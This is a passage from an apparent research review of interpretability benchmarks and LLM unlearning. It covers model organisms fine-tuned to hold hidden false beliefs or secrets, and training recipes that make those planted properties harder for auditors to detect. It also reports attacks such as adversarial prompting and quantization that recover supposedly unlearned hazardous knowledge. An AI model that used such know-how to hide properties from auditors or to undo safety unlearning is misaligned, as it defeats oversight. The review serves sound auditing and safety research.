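With 500 latents removed, better SAEs scored worse on SCR. Even with the usual 10 removed, an artificial SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's correlation with true quality was even higher, at 0.71, when the test used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, which casts doubt on its otherwise respectable figure. With the usual 10 latents removed, TPP had no correlation with true quality. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed both fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

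Automatic descriptions varied by only 0.5% between runs. Chanin couldn't check whether they were correct, because the artificial data contains no words to describe. However, results from random networks show that a score can be highly repeatable and still fail to measure what a model has learned.

The most reliable test was the version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues collected, instead of the original version's five. But none of the tests could clearly separate four closely related SAE designs. On several tests, a different design scored best each time Chanin retrained the SAEs from a new random seed, so a published improvement as small as the differences between these designs could easily be luck.

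Chanin helped to create both SAEBench and the artificial data, so he knows the tests well but did not judge them against an independent standard. The results also depended on the details of the artificial data. When he changed them, the correlation for SCR with 10 latents removed ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although some of that range may come from the sampling of tasks. He acknowledges that a test that passes on artificial data may still mislead on a real language model.

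### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A model organism is a real language model that researchers have fine-tuned to have a hidden property, such as a false belief. Because they planted the property themselves, they can check whether an interpretability method discovers it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from machine-written documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats after training only on lists of numbers.

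The experimenters ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each organism and through the model it came from. At the middle layer, they subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the result over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

Here h(j) is the activation at token j. The texts are unrelated to cakes or cats and cover varied subjects, so the average contains mainly what fine-tuning adds to every text.

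Minder and colleagues interpreted δ in two ways. First, they converted it into the tokens it most resembles, and 20% to 80% of those tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Second, they added a multiple of δ to the organism's activations as it generated text, a technique called steering. When they prompted the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, steering produced one about coffee for cat lovers.

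They gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of organisms. An agent without the readings did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent also earned a high grade for detail on 30% of organisms, compared with 1% for the second.

The likely cause is uniform training data. If every document is about baking, a constant push towards baking makes every one of them easier to predict, and nothing in the training penalises that push on other subjects. The repeated openings of TinyStories create a similar opportunity. To test the explanation, Minder and colleagues removed only the part of the change that lies along δ:

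h_new = P·h_original + (1 − P)·h_tuned

where P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ. Suppose the original activation is (1, 2), the tuned one is (5, 3), and δ points along the first number. The new activation is then (1, 3). In all three models they tested, this made the organisms worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. In two of the three, it also made them better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the push were a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much during fine-tuning that replacing its activations along almost any direction did some harm.

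Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace considerably, even at one web text for every ten documents. With equal numbers of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the general subject. The organisms also learned the false facts less well, especially the organism based on Llama 3.2 1B, which lost both its trace and much of its false belief.

Broad fine-tuning, such as turning a base model into a chat model, left little or no trace. The trace of narrow fine-tuning was so strong that the agent could still read it when the organism was compared with the base model, even though δ then also contained all the effects of chat training. A method that uncovers a hidden property in such an organism may therefore have detected the subject of the training documents, and a property acquired in ordinary training may not leave such a trace. Minder and colleagues recommend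 mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without removing the organism's property. They remain optimistic about using organisms as tests, provided that researchers make them harder and more realistic.

### How much depends on the recipe

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 model organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The organisms treated false facts about baking as true, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in military conversations. For each property, the researchers varied the training.

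Szablewski and colleagues used seven training recipes. In six, they fine-tuned a finished model on one of three kinds of data: conversations that show the behaviour, documents that imply it, or pairs of answers from which the model learns to prefer one. They used each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they placed the preference pairs inside OLMo's original post-training data, to imitate a property that a model picks up along with everything else it learns. They also trained 96 "students", which learned a property only by imitating the answers of an organism based on the other model.

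A stronger behaviour is presumably easier to detect, so a fair comparison must hold its strength constant. Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each organism showed the behaviour on prompts designed to trigger it, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the rates were similar across recipes. Nearly all the organisms ended within six percentage points of the integrated version. On other prompts, the behaviour appeared in at most 1% of replies. Their main results also exclude a group of submarine organisms that an investigator could identify from ordinary replies.

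An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an oracle led an investigator to the right property when the prompts were unrelated to that property.

| How the organism acquired the property | Average success |
|---|---|
| All seven recipes together | 41.1% |
| Integrated into post-training | 10.8% |
| Imitation of any trained organism | 16.3% |
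| Imitation of one fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |

The integrated organisms were the hardest or second hardest to interpret with both the oracle and steering, for nearly every property and model. Another method, which converts activation differences directly into tokens, produced at least one exception. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of integration, because the only integrated recipe used preference pairs. Integrating conversations or documents may or may not have the same effect.

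Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students may be hard to interpret because they learn from answers in the teacher's normal style, without the oddities of specially written training data. They propose imitation as a simple way to make difficult tests, since it doesn't require access to a model's full post-training data.

Mixing in unrelated data had inconsistent effects, unlike in Minder and colleagues' study. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the property substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four. The results may differ partly because the behaviour weakened with mixing in the earlier study but stayed equally strong here. The methods also differ. When Szablewski and colleagues converted activation differences into tokens, a method closer to the earlier study's, mixing tended to make the property harder to find.

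Even with the same recipe, submarine organisms trained on newly generated synthetic data were harder to interpret than those trained on data from outside sources, so machine-written text does not always make a planted property easier to find. Changing the order of the data made little difference, although the experimenters checked this only for the baking facts. The ranking of the recipes often changed from one property to another, and sometimes from OLMo to Gemma.

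Here too, a method should at least be able to find a planted property, but success is only weak evidence that it would find properties models acquire in practice. The same behaviour can be several times easier to detect with one training recipe than with another, and nobody knows which recipe is most realistic. Szablewski and colleagues expect properties that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but have not tested this. They recommend that benchmarks include many recipes and match the strength of the behaviour across them. They also call for tests with larger models and properties such as deception, because their own test models are small and the planted behaviours harmless. The methods generally did best when they could compare a test model with the model it was trained from, but auditors of commercial models often don't have the original.

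## Unlearning repeated over model sizes

Unlearning researchers also plant things in models, usually invented facts, and later try to remove them. They can plant the same facts in models of several sizes, remove them in the same way, and see which models forget more, but few have done so. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) reported such a study in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* and knew of no earlier systematic one.

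### What unlearning methods minimise

A developer who has kept detailed records of training can delete examples exactly by replaying it without them, as Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, showed for models of up to 2.8B parameters. Most methods instead train the finished model further. The survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, gives the objective that most of them share, which in its simplest form is

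L = L_forget + λ·L_retain

The forget loss falls as the model becomes less likely to reproduce the forget set. The retain loss, weighted by λ, penalises worse performance on the retain set or any departure from the original model's predictions there.

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x. Gradient ascent minimises

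L_forget = average of log π(y|x)

A logarithm has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Nothing in the loss stops the damage from spreading to the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the current probability with π₀(y|x), the probability before unlearning:

L_forget = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β·log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)])

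Here σ is the sigmoid function and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. For each example, NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

At the start, r and the factor are both 1, so the two methods change the model equally. With β = 1, the factor drops to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. NPO therefore barely changes the model on examples it has already suppressed.

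A gentler forget loss such as NPO doesn't always protect the model. Di Gennaro and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2 7B. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, utility on the retain set fell from 0.628 to 0.459 with gradient ascent and to 0.533 with NPO. On the news part of MUSE, both methods reduced the score for retained knowledge from 54.9 to zero. Adding a retain loss to NPO kept that score at 44.4, but the model also kept most of what it was supposed to forget.

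SimNPO, a later variant, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length, so that neither the answer's length nor its original probability determines how strongly the method trains the model against it.

### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

To study the effect of model size, Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TOFU, then tried to make them unlearn a tenth of the dataset. They measured recall with ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. Exact recall is the score on the original questions, and paraphrased recall is the score on reworded ones.

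To describe how recall changed with size, they fitted a power law,

s = C·N^α

where s is the score and N is the number of parameters in billions. After fine-tuning, α was 0.269 for exact recall and 0.111 for paraphrased recall. By these curves, going from 0.5B to 7B roughly doubles exact recall but raises paraphrased recall by only about a third. Larger models therefore gained more at repeating an answer to a familiar question than at giving it when the question changed.

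Part of this growth may not be memory. Before any fine-tuning, the 0.5B model scored 0.198 on exact recall and the 7B model 0.425, although TOFU's questions are about fictional authors. Answers can earn ROUGE points for ordinary phrasing. For example, "The author's name is Hina Ameen" shares most of its words with the same sentence about anyone else. The curves were fitted to the whole score, including this baseline. But the baseline was nearly the same for paraphrased questions, so it doesn't explain why exact recall grew faster.

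Di Gennaro and colleagues then unlearned the forget set with SimNPO and with their own method, Margin Self-Correction (MASC). MASC compares each token of an answer in the forget set with the model's most likely alternatives (ten in the main TOFU experiment). If the original token still clearly dominates, MASC lowers its logit and raises those of the alternatives. Training stops once few enough original tokens dominate in a small sample of the forget set.

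The table gives the scores after unlearning at the two ends of the range, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Score after unlearning | SimNPO, 0.5B | SimNPO, 7B | MASC, 0.5B | MASC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall of the forget set | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Paraphrased recall of the forget set | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Utility on the retain set | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

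Recall of the forget set was roughly level across model sizes, while utility on the retain set was about 50% higher in the largest model than in the smallest. The curves fit the utility scores closely but the recall scores poorly, as expected if recall has no trend with size.

MASC's recall scores are similar across model sizes partly because its stopping rule ends training at a fixed degree of forgetting. SimNPO has no such rule, so its scores are better evidence that model size made little difference to forgetting.

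The utility result is harder to interpret because Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report utility at each size before unlearning, and a larger model may have started higher. If the 7B model began at 0.70 and the 0.5B model at 0.45, for example, the larger one would have lost more utility to SimNPO, although it still finished well ahead. The study supports the claim that a larger model is more useful after unlearning, but not the stronger claim that unlearning harms it less.

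Similar recall scores could also mean different things at different model sizes. The proper comparison is with a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. For Llama 2 7B, such a model had an exact recall score of about 0.40 on the forget questions, so scores near 0.4 may be about right for a 7B model. A 0.5B model that had never seen the answers might well score lower, since its score started much lower. In that case, the small Qwen model forgot less completely than the large one, even though their scores were similar.

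These results come from one model family and one synthetic benchmark, and the models learned the facts by fine-tuning shortly before the removal. The recall scores also measure only whether the model gives the answer when asked. In a separate test on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded the parameters of unlearned 7B models to four bits, a common way to save memory. SimNPO's score for word-for-word reproduction rose from 0 to 71, against 94 for a rounded model without unlearning, so SimNPO had evidently suppressed much of the text without removing it. MASC's score stayed below 1.

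### Other comparisons of size

A second family gives a similar result on the same benchmark. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports overall unlearning scores for SimNPO of 0.681 on Llama 3.2 1B, 0.688 on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.752 on Llama 3.1 8B (higher is better). Adding the paper's proposed training term raised the scores to 0.731, 0.785 and 0.797. The largest model scored best with and without the term, but without it the 3B model scored only 0.007 higher than the 1B model. The paper attributes the size of the term's benefit to how badly SimNPO was calibrated on each model, not to scale.

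*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) had already reported a less favourable trend in much smaller models. Krishnan and colleagues trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. The models learned to answer questions about the other half too, with around 80% accuracy. The researchers then had the models unlearn questions and answers about some of those people, one attribute at a time, such as their employers. They tested the result both by asking the questions and by having the model complete a sentence from the biography.

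After unlearning, the 20M model answered fewer than 20% of the questions correctly, but it could still complete many of the biographies, especially those that had appeared ten times as often in training. With gradient ascent and SimNPO, this gap widened with model size, as larger models answered fewer questions correctly and retained more of the biographies.

This does not contradict the Qwen study, because the tests differ. TOFU's paraphrased questions are similar to the questions in the forget set. Krishnan and colleagues had models complete biographies that were never used in unlearning, which tests whether the fact is still available by a different route. If Di Gennaro and colleagues had included such a test, their recall scores might have risen with size instead of staying level. Nobody has checked this in the Qwen models, and a trend among models below 210 million parameters may not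 continue into the billions.

Any comparison of sizes also depends on how well each model learned the facts before unlearning. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on two existing unlearning benchmarks of invented people. The models barely learned such facts as the people's names, but their recall improved when they were trained on more questions and answers about a person. If a small model learned less than a large one, it will recall less after unlearning even if the method did nothing, so researchers need to know what each model recalled beforehand.

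### Texts inserted during pretraining

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the open Hubble models to study memorisation under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model has two versions, one trained on the web text alone and one with book passages, biographies, test questions and other material inserted. The researchers chose at random which texts to insert and how often, from once to 256 times, and left others out entirely. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens.

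Because the choice was random, texts that a model saw and texts that it didn't should differ only by chance. Wei and colleagues could therefore measure memorisation by testing whether the model predicts the inserted texts better than the unseen ones. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing the two in this way, using the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies inserted | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B |
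|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 1B model's scores at 64 copies are close to the 8B model's at 16, so by this measure the smaller model needs roughly four times as many copies to memorise as much. The larger model also memorised more on the study's other tests at the same number of copies. Both results are consistent with the Qwen study's finding that larger models memorise more, although Hubble has only two model sizes.

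Wei and colleagues tested unlearning only on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. They used biographies and passages from little-read books that they had inserted 256 times. They put half of each kind in the forget set and the other half in the "keep" set, which the model should still remember. The test set contained texts of the same kind that the model had never seen. An ideal method would leave the model no better on the forget set than an otherwise identical model trained without the insertions, and unchanged on the other two sets.

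They tried three methods with a range of settings. RMU and RR redirect the model's internal activations on the forget set, while SatImp, the most successful of the three, adjusts all the parameters. None reached the target on both the keep set and the test set. As the model forgot the chosen texts, it also got worse on their neighbours and on similar texts it had never seen. With the biographies, for example, it apparently forgot some of the format as well as the facts about particular people.

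The retain loss in the main experiment used Wikipedia text, which did little to protect biographies or novels. But when Wei and colleagues used the keep set as the retain set, the overall pattern was the same, and RMU and RR did worse.

### Are larger models easier to unlearn?

The Qwen study tests unlearning on models of different sizes but uses knowledge that the models have only just acquired. Hubble uses more realistic knowledge, mixed into pretraining at a known frequency, but tests unlearning at only one model size. Its result therefore doesn't show that unlearning is harder in larger models. It also can't be compared directly with the Qwen result, because the two studies share no unlearning method and Hubble's keep set is a much stricter test of whether a method removes only its target.

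When a model learns a fact may also matter. In six other Hubble models, all 1B, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during certain stages of training. Texts confined to the first quarter had faded by the end, while those confined to the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. Fine-tuning adds facts even later. Nobody has tested whether such recently learned facts are easier to remove than older ones that are memorized equally strongly, so the Qwen trend may not hold for facts from pretraining.

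For invented facts added by fine-tuning, there is moderate evidence that, among models of up to 8 billion parameters, larger ones tend to achieve a better combination of forgetting and remaining ability. It is unknown whether they lose less ability through unlearning. For facts learned in training from scratch, the only comparison across sizes used tiny GPT-2 models, and the larger ones kept more. These studies provide no evidence that size makes it easier to remove what a commercial model learned from its original corpus. A larger model would also have more to remove, because a smaller one must see a text several times as often to memorise it.

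The 1B and 8B Hubble models would allow a direct test, since both are public and were trained on the same inserted texts. Researchers could run the same unlearning method on each, using the texts inserted 256 times, which both models have clearly memorised, and measure how far each model's performance on the keep set falls from its own starting point.

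## Unlearning benchmarks compared with the removal of real knowledge

Most research on unlearning reports success as a benchmark score. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested models with separate sets of questions about what to forget and what to retain. How well such scores measure the removal of real knowledge depends partly on whether a method can score well by using a shortcut, and on whether facts that experimenters inject by fine-tuning behave like facts from pretraining.

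### One prompt about two authors

Benchmarks normally ask forget questions and retain questions one at a time, so a method can score well by detecting which kind it has received. Thaker and colleagues made that harder by joining two TOFU questions into one prompt. The first asks for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, who is in the forget set, and the second asks for the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953, who is in the retain set.

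A model that had never seen the forget set named the second author, Adwoa Ampomah, and gave only a vague answer about historical fiction for the first. A successfully unlearned model should respond the same way. A model trained to prefer refusals on the forget set replied that it wasn't sure it could help, so it failed to answer the second question as well. A third system used ECO, which corrupts the model's input when a classifier detects a forget-set question. It named both authors, including the one it should have forgotten.

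Across many such pairs, models unlearned with either method answered the retain question much worse than when Thaker and colleagues asked it alone. Models unlearned with gradient ascent gave worse answers to single questions, but pairing the questions hardly changed their answers, so the longer prompt is unlikely to be the main difficulty. A benchmark of single questions would show the weakness of gradient ascent, but not that pairing has little effect on it.

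The change to WMDP was even smaller. In the harmless multiple-choice questions that test what a model has retained, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer per question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget documents. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The original model generally did better on the altered questions. But after unlearning with RMU, the method published with WMDP, the model's accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points, to little better than guessing.

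RMU trains a model to produce random activations on the forget documents. A single term from those documents can evidently disrupt an answer even when the question is about something else. The usual retain score doesn't capture this if harmless questions rarely contain such terms. A low score on hazardous questions is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost the knowledge or may only fail when a question contains those terms.

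### High scores without forgetting

Every question-and-answer pair in TOFU is about one author and, with rare exceptions, gives the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues therefore wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the names in the forget set and substitutes a refusal when it finds one. Although the model itself had forgotten nothing, the filter blocked every forget question when the set contained 1% or 5% of the authors, and 99.7% when it contained 10%. The model still answered all the retain questions correctly.

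Such filters can be useful in practice, as Thaker and colleagues accept. But searching for names would work less well outside TOFU, because real people share names and a question can describe someone without naming them.

On WMDP, the classifier in the first version of ECO separated the hazardous questions from the retain questions perfectly, but it relied on a sentence that the test software adds to the start of each question to name its topic. The topics of the retain questions generally happened to include the word "college", which the hazardous topics did not. Without the opening sentence, the classifier was right only 37% of the time.

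Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, came across a different shortcut on MUSE. Their method leaves a large model unchanged and uses two small models to correct its logits as it writes:

new logit = ℓ_P + α·(ℓ_q − ℓ_p)

Here ℓ_P is the large model's logit for a token, ℓ_p comes from a small model trained on the forget set, ℓ_q comes from a small model not trained on it, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "Abilov" a logit of 10 and "Ivanov" a logit of 8. The two small models give "Ivanov" the same logit, but the one trained on the forget set gives "Abilov" 7 and the other gives it 3. With α = 1, the logit for "Abilov" drops to 6, so "Ivanov" becomes the more likely of the two.

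The small models usually had more than a billion parameters. To find out how much their size mattered, Merchant and Levy replaced them with trigram models, which predict a token from counts of how often it followed the previous two. A trigram model can't recognise a reworded fact. Yet trigram models did surprisingly well on some MUSE settings, though they failed almost entirely on TOFU. Merchant and Levy found that the MUSE questions where trigrams worked tended to resemble the training text.

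A method can therefore pass part of MUSE by suppressing familiar phrases. The failure on TOFU suggests that its questions require more than this, though the scoring may also contribute. TOFU answers have to be longer, and the version Merchant and Levy used penalises incoherent ones, so a crude correction could lose points for bad writing as well as for retaining the knowledge. However, TOFU is not harder in every respect, because a search for names almost solves it.

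### A twentieth of the forget set

A coreset is a small part of a dataset that gives about the same result as the whole. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, looked for coresets in the forget sets of WMDP and MUSE. The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B on WMDP. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on the hazardous questions, where guessing gives 25%, and the second is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

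| Method and subject | No unlearning | Full forget set | Random 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.7 / 58.5 | 30.5 / 57.5 | 28.0 / 56.7 |
| NPO, biology | 64.7 / 58.5 | 25.9 / 52.2 | 27.5 / 54.1 |
| RMU, computer security | 44.5 / 58.5 | 26.4 / 57.9 | 26.7 / 57.9 |
| NPO, computer security | 44.5 / 58.5 | 31.8 / 56.8 | 32.8 / 57.2 |

Unlearning with a random 5% of the documents worked about as well as using all of them. Small samples were also enough to reduce word-for-word reproduction of the forget set on MUSE. Three selection methods more elaborate than random sampling did little or no better.

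RMU normally goes through the WMDP forget set once, but it needed more passes to reach a similar result with smaller sets, and over 70 with 1% of the documents. Seventy passes through 1% of the text cover roughly as many words as 0.7 of a pass through all of it, so the experiment reduced the variety of the text while keeping the amount of training similar.

To explain the effect, Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the words in each small set that were most relevant to biosecurity, then ran RMU on only those words for 300 passes. This produced most of the fall in accuracy on the hazardous questions. The words no longer form sentences and state few facts, if any, so RMU can produce most of its effect on WMDP accuracy without the information in the documents.

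### An easy test or good generalisation?

The coreset effect can also be read more favourably. In most of machine learning, getting the same result from a twentieth of the examples would count as good generalisation. Unlearning on WMDP is meant to remove knowledge of a subject, not of particular documents. Nobody can list every text on a hazardous subject, so a method that needed all of them could not be used in practice.

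Some of the other tests by Pal and colleagues support this view. They mixed the parameters of a model that had unlearned from a small set with those of a model that had used the full set:

θ(α) = α·θ_small + (1 − α)·θ_full

Accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed about the same for all values of α between 0 and 1. A mixture of two models with unrelated solutions would usually perform differently from both, so the small set seems to change the model in much the same way as the full one. An attack using adversarial prompts also had a similar effect on both kinds of model, raising accuracy on the hazardous questions by 21.8 points after unlearning with the full set and by 20.7 points after unlearning with 5% of it.

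But the two kinds of model differed when Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO models on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics. Both recovered some of the hazardous knowledge, and in some tests the models that had unlearned from a small set recovered it faster and more fully.

The similarities show that the small set can substitute for the full one, but not that either removes the knowledge, because both models may be reacting to vocabulary. The "SARS-CoV-2" experiment suggests that RMU generalises too broadly. RMU also lowered accuracy on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, in results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce from the WMDP paper.

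Pal and colleagues suspect that the forget documents overlap heavily, and that the coreset effect might shrink considerably if the documents were independent. An experiment in *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The model had learned ten question-and-answer pairs for each of 20 invented TOFU authors, and the researchers used gradient ascent on five of each author's pairs. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers.

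| Facts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The five in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| The other five about the same author | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

Unlearning weakened the model's recall of the omitted facts about an author only about as much as its recall of facts about unrelated authors, so the loss was mostly general damage. An author's birthplace is little help in predicting the titles of their books, whereas two articles about viruses share many words and ideas. The two studies used different methods and models, so this contrast is only suggestive.

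A better test would combine hazardous questions that avoid the typical vocabulary of the hazardous topic with harmless questions that use it. A model that has lost the knowledge should fail the hazardous questions and pass the harmless ones, while a model that reacts to certain words should do the opposite. Thaker and colleagues' altered questions provide the harmless set.

### Real and invented faces

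Shortcuts aside, facts from pretraining may be harder to remove than injected ones. A fair test has to compare facts of the same kind. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this in two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. It compares real people with invented ones who have synthetic faces, and real landmarks with fictitious ones such as the Scarlet Whispers Abbey, supposedly completed in the 11th century. The models had already learned about the real people and landmarks in pretraining. Chew and colleagues injected 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks by fine-tuning.

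They then applied NPO with identical settings to each set and measured performance on questions that included a picture. In both models, performance on injected knowledge fell sharply within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), while performance on pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The difference was smaller when they averaged over eight unlearning methods, because some methods caused hardly any forgetting and others made the model collapse.

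Chew and colleagues selected the settings using only real people and objects, so the settings are unlikely to have favoured the invented facts. But the real and invented facts differ in more ways than when the model learned them. A famous building may appear in the pretraining data thousands of times, in many contexts. Chew and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, both to inject the invented facts and for unlearning. A change confined to a few added parameters may be unusually easy to undo, and the researchers did not test full fine-tuning.

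The main benchmark from Chew and colleagues covers real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. It reveals two problems specific to images. First, a model may forget only the photographs used for unlearning. Many earlier benchmarks tested models on the same photographs they had used for unlearning. Chew and colleagues often found less forgetting when they tested models on new photographs of the same subjects.

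The other problem is that the model may lose the link between a picture and its subject but keep what it knows about the subject. After RMU, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a picture fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the question named the subject instead of showing it, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. Guessing would score far higher than 2.5%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to questions with these pictures. Text-only models have no such link, so results with images may not apply to them.

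### The cost to other knowledge

Chew and colleagues did not measure whether removing pretrained knowledge does more harm to other abilities than removing injected knowledge. They argue for this mathematically instead. Let γ be the amount by which the model's score on the target must fall. Under their assumptions, the loss in its score on other knowledge is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

K is the most the target score can change per unit of movement in the parameters, so changing the score by γ requires moving them by at least γ/K. The constant μ sets how quickly other knowledge degrades as the parameters move, and ε₀ limits how much that knowledge might improve at first. With K = 2, μ = 1, ε₀ = 0.05 and γ = 0.4, the minimum loss of other knowledge is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. Doubling γ to 0.8 raises it to 0.06, because the harm grows with the square of the distance.

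For injected knowledge, the minimum harm to other knowledge is zero, because the developer could restore the model from before fine-tuning. But NPO and other methods may not find a harmless solution. For pretrained knowledge, the proof assumes that any sufficiently large change to the model harms its other knowledge, which is close to what it sets out to prove. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that the result depends on it.

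In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) measured how unlearning affects a model's general abilities. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 invented people and had it unlearn 50 of them. They also had the original model unlearn 20 celebrities about whom it already answered questions accurately. They tried gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model, and NPO. Accuracy on the targets fell in both cases. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the model lost at most about 10% of its original score after unlearning the invented people, but more than 90% after unlearning the celebrities.

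This is the most direct evidence that removing pretrained knowledge does more harm than removing injected knowledge, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The two experiments used different numbers of people, and the paper mentions LoRA only for the one with injected knowledge. If the other experiment changed all the parameters, that could account for much of the damage. The choice of which parameters to train made a large difference in another of the paper's tests. Gradient ascent reduced the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8 when the researchers trained only the language model, but to 71.1 when they also trained the part that connects it to the image encoder.

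Removing injected knowledge could also damage a model's general ability. When Kawakami and colleagues split the 50 invented people into five groups and removed knowledge of one group after another, the model had lost almost all its general ability by the end.

The choice of targets may also widen the gap. Kawakami and colleagues drew their 20 targets from a pool of 45 celebrities, whom they had selected from 153 because the model answered questions about them accurately. Facts about less famous people might be easier to remove.

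The Hubble models would allow a more closely matched comparison. Researchers could fine-tune the version without inserted texts on the biographies in the other version's pretraining data, then unlearn those biographies from both. They would still have to check that both models had learned the biographies equally well before unlearning.

### How the wording of a fact affects its removal

A fact may appear in many different sentences in pretraining data, usually alongside other facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) studied both conditions by fine-tuning models on text they could control. They used an extended version of TOFU and 862 facts about 100 invented people. Some models learned each fact from one sentence, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father," and others from several paraphrases.

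They then unlearned some of the facts to varying degrees and plotted how much the model still knew of the other facts against how much it still knew of the targeted ones. The area under this curve is larger when the model loses the targeted facts first. One version of the measure divides each score by its value before unlearning, so an area of 0.5 means that the model loses both sets of facts at the same rate.

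Removal worked at least as well after training on paraphrased text in 44 of 48 comparisons. Half of these comparisons used a version of the measure that doesn't correct for how well the model knew the facts initially. This gave models trained on paraphrases an advantage, because they knew the facts better when questioned in new words. With the correction, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. For one Llama 2 7B set-up, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.65, but for another it fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

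Putting several facts into one passage had a clearer effect. Wu and colleagues trained models on short biographies, then tried to remove individual facts. Most of the corrected scores were close to 0.5, so the models lost the target facts hardly any faster than the facts they were supposed to keep. The scores improved when the researchers removed everything about a person at once. They also improved, by 0.09 to 0.14, when each passage was a list of sentences instead of a connected biography.

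If these results also hold for pretraining, varied wording can't explain why pretrained knowledge is hard to remove, since it seems to make removal easier. A better candidate explanation is that the same passage often mixes facts to remove with facts to keep. For example, an encyclopedia article about a politician may contain a home address that should be removed along with a voting record that should be kept. TOFU doesn't have this problem because its forget set includes either all the facts about an author or none of them. Wu and colleagues did not test models during pretraining, and the facts a commercial model learned also differ in frequency, age and connections to other facts.

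### Forget sets that do not match the model's knowledge

An experimenter who injects knowledge into a model knows what it learned and can put exactly that in the forget set. A person who asks a company to remove their details doesn't know which ones its model has learned, so their request may leave out facts the model has learned and include others it hasn't.

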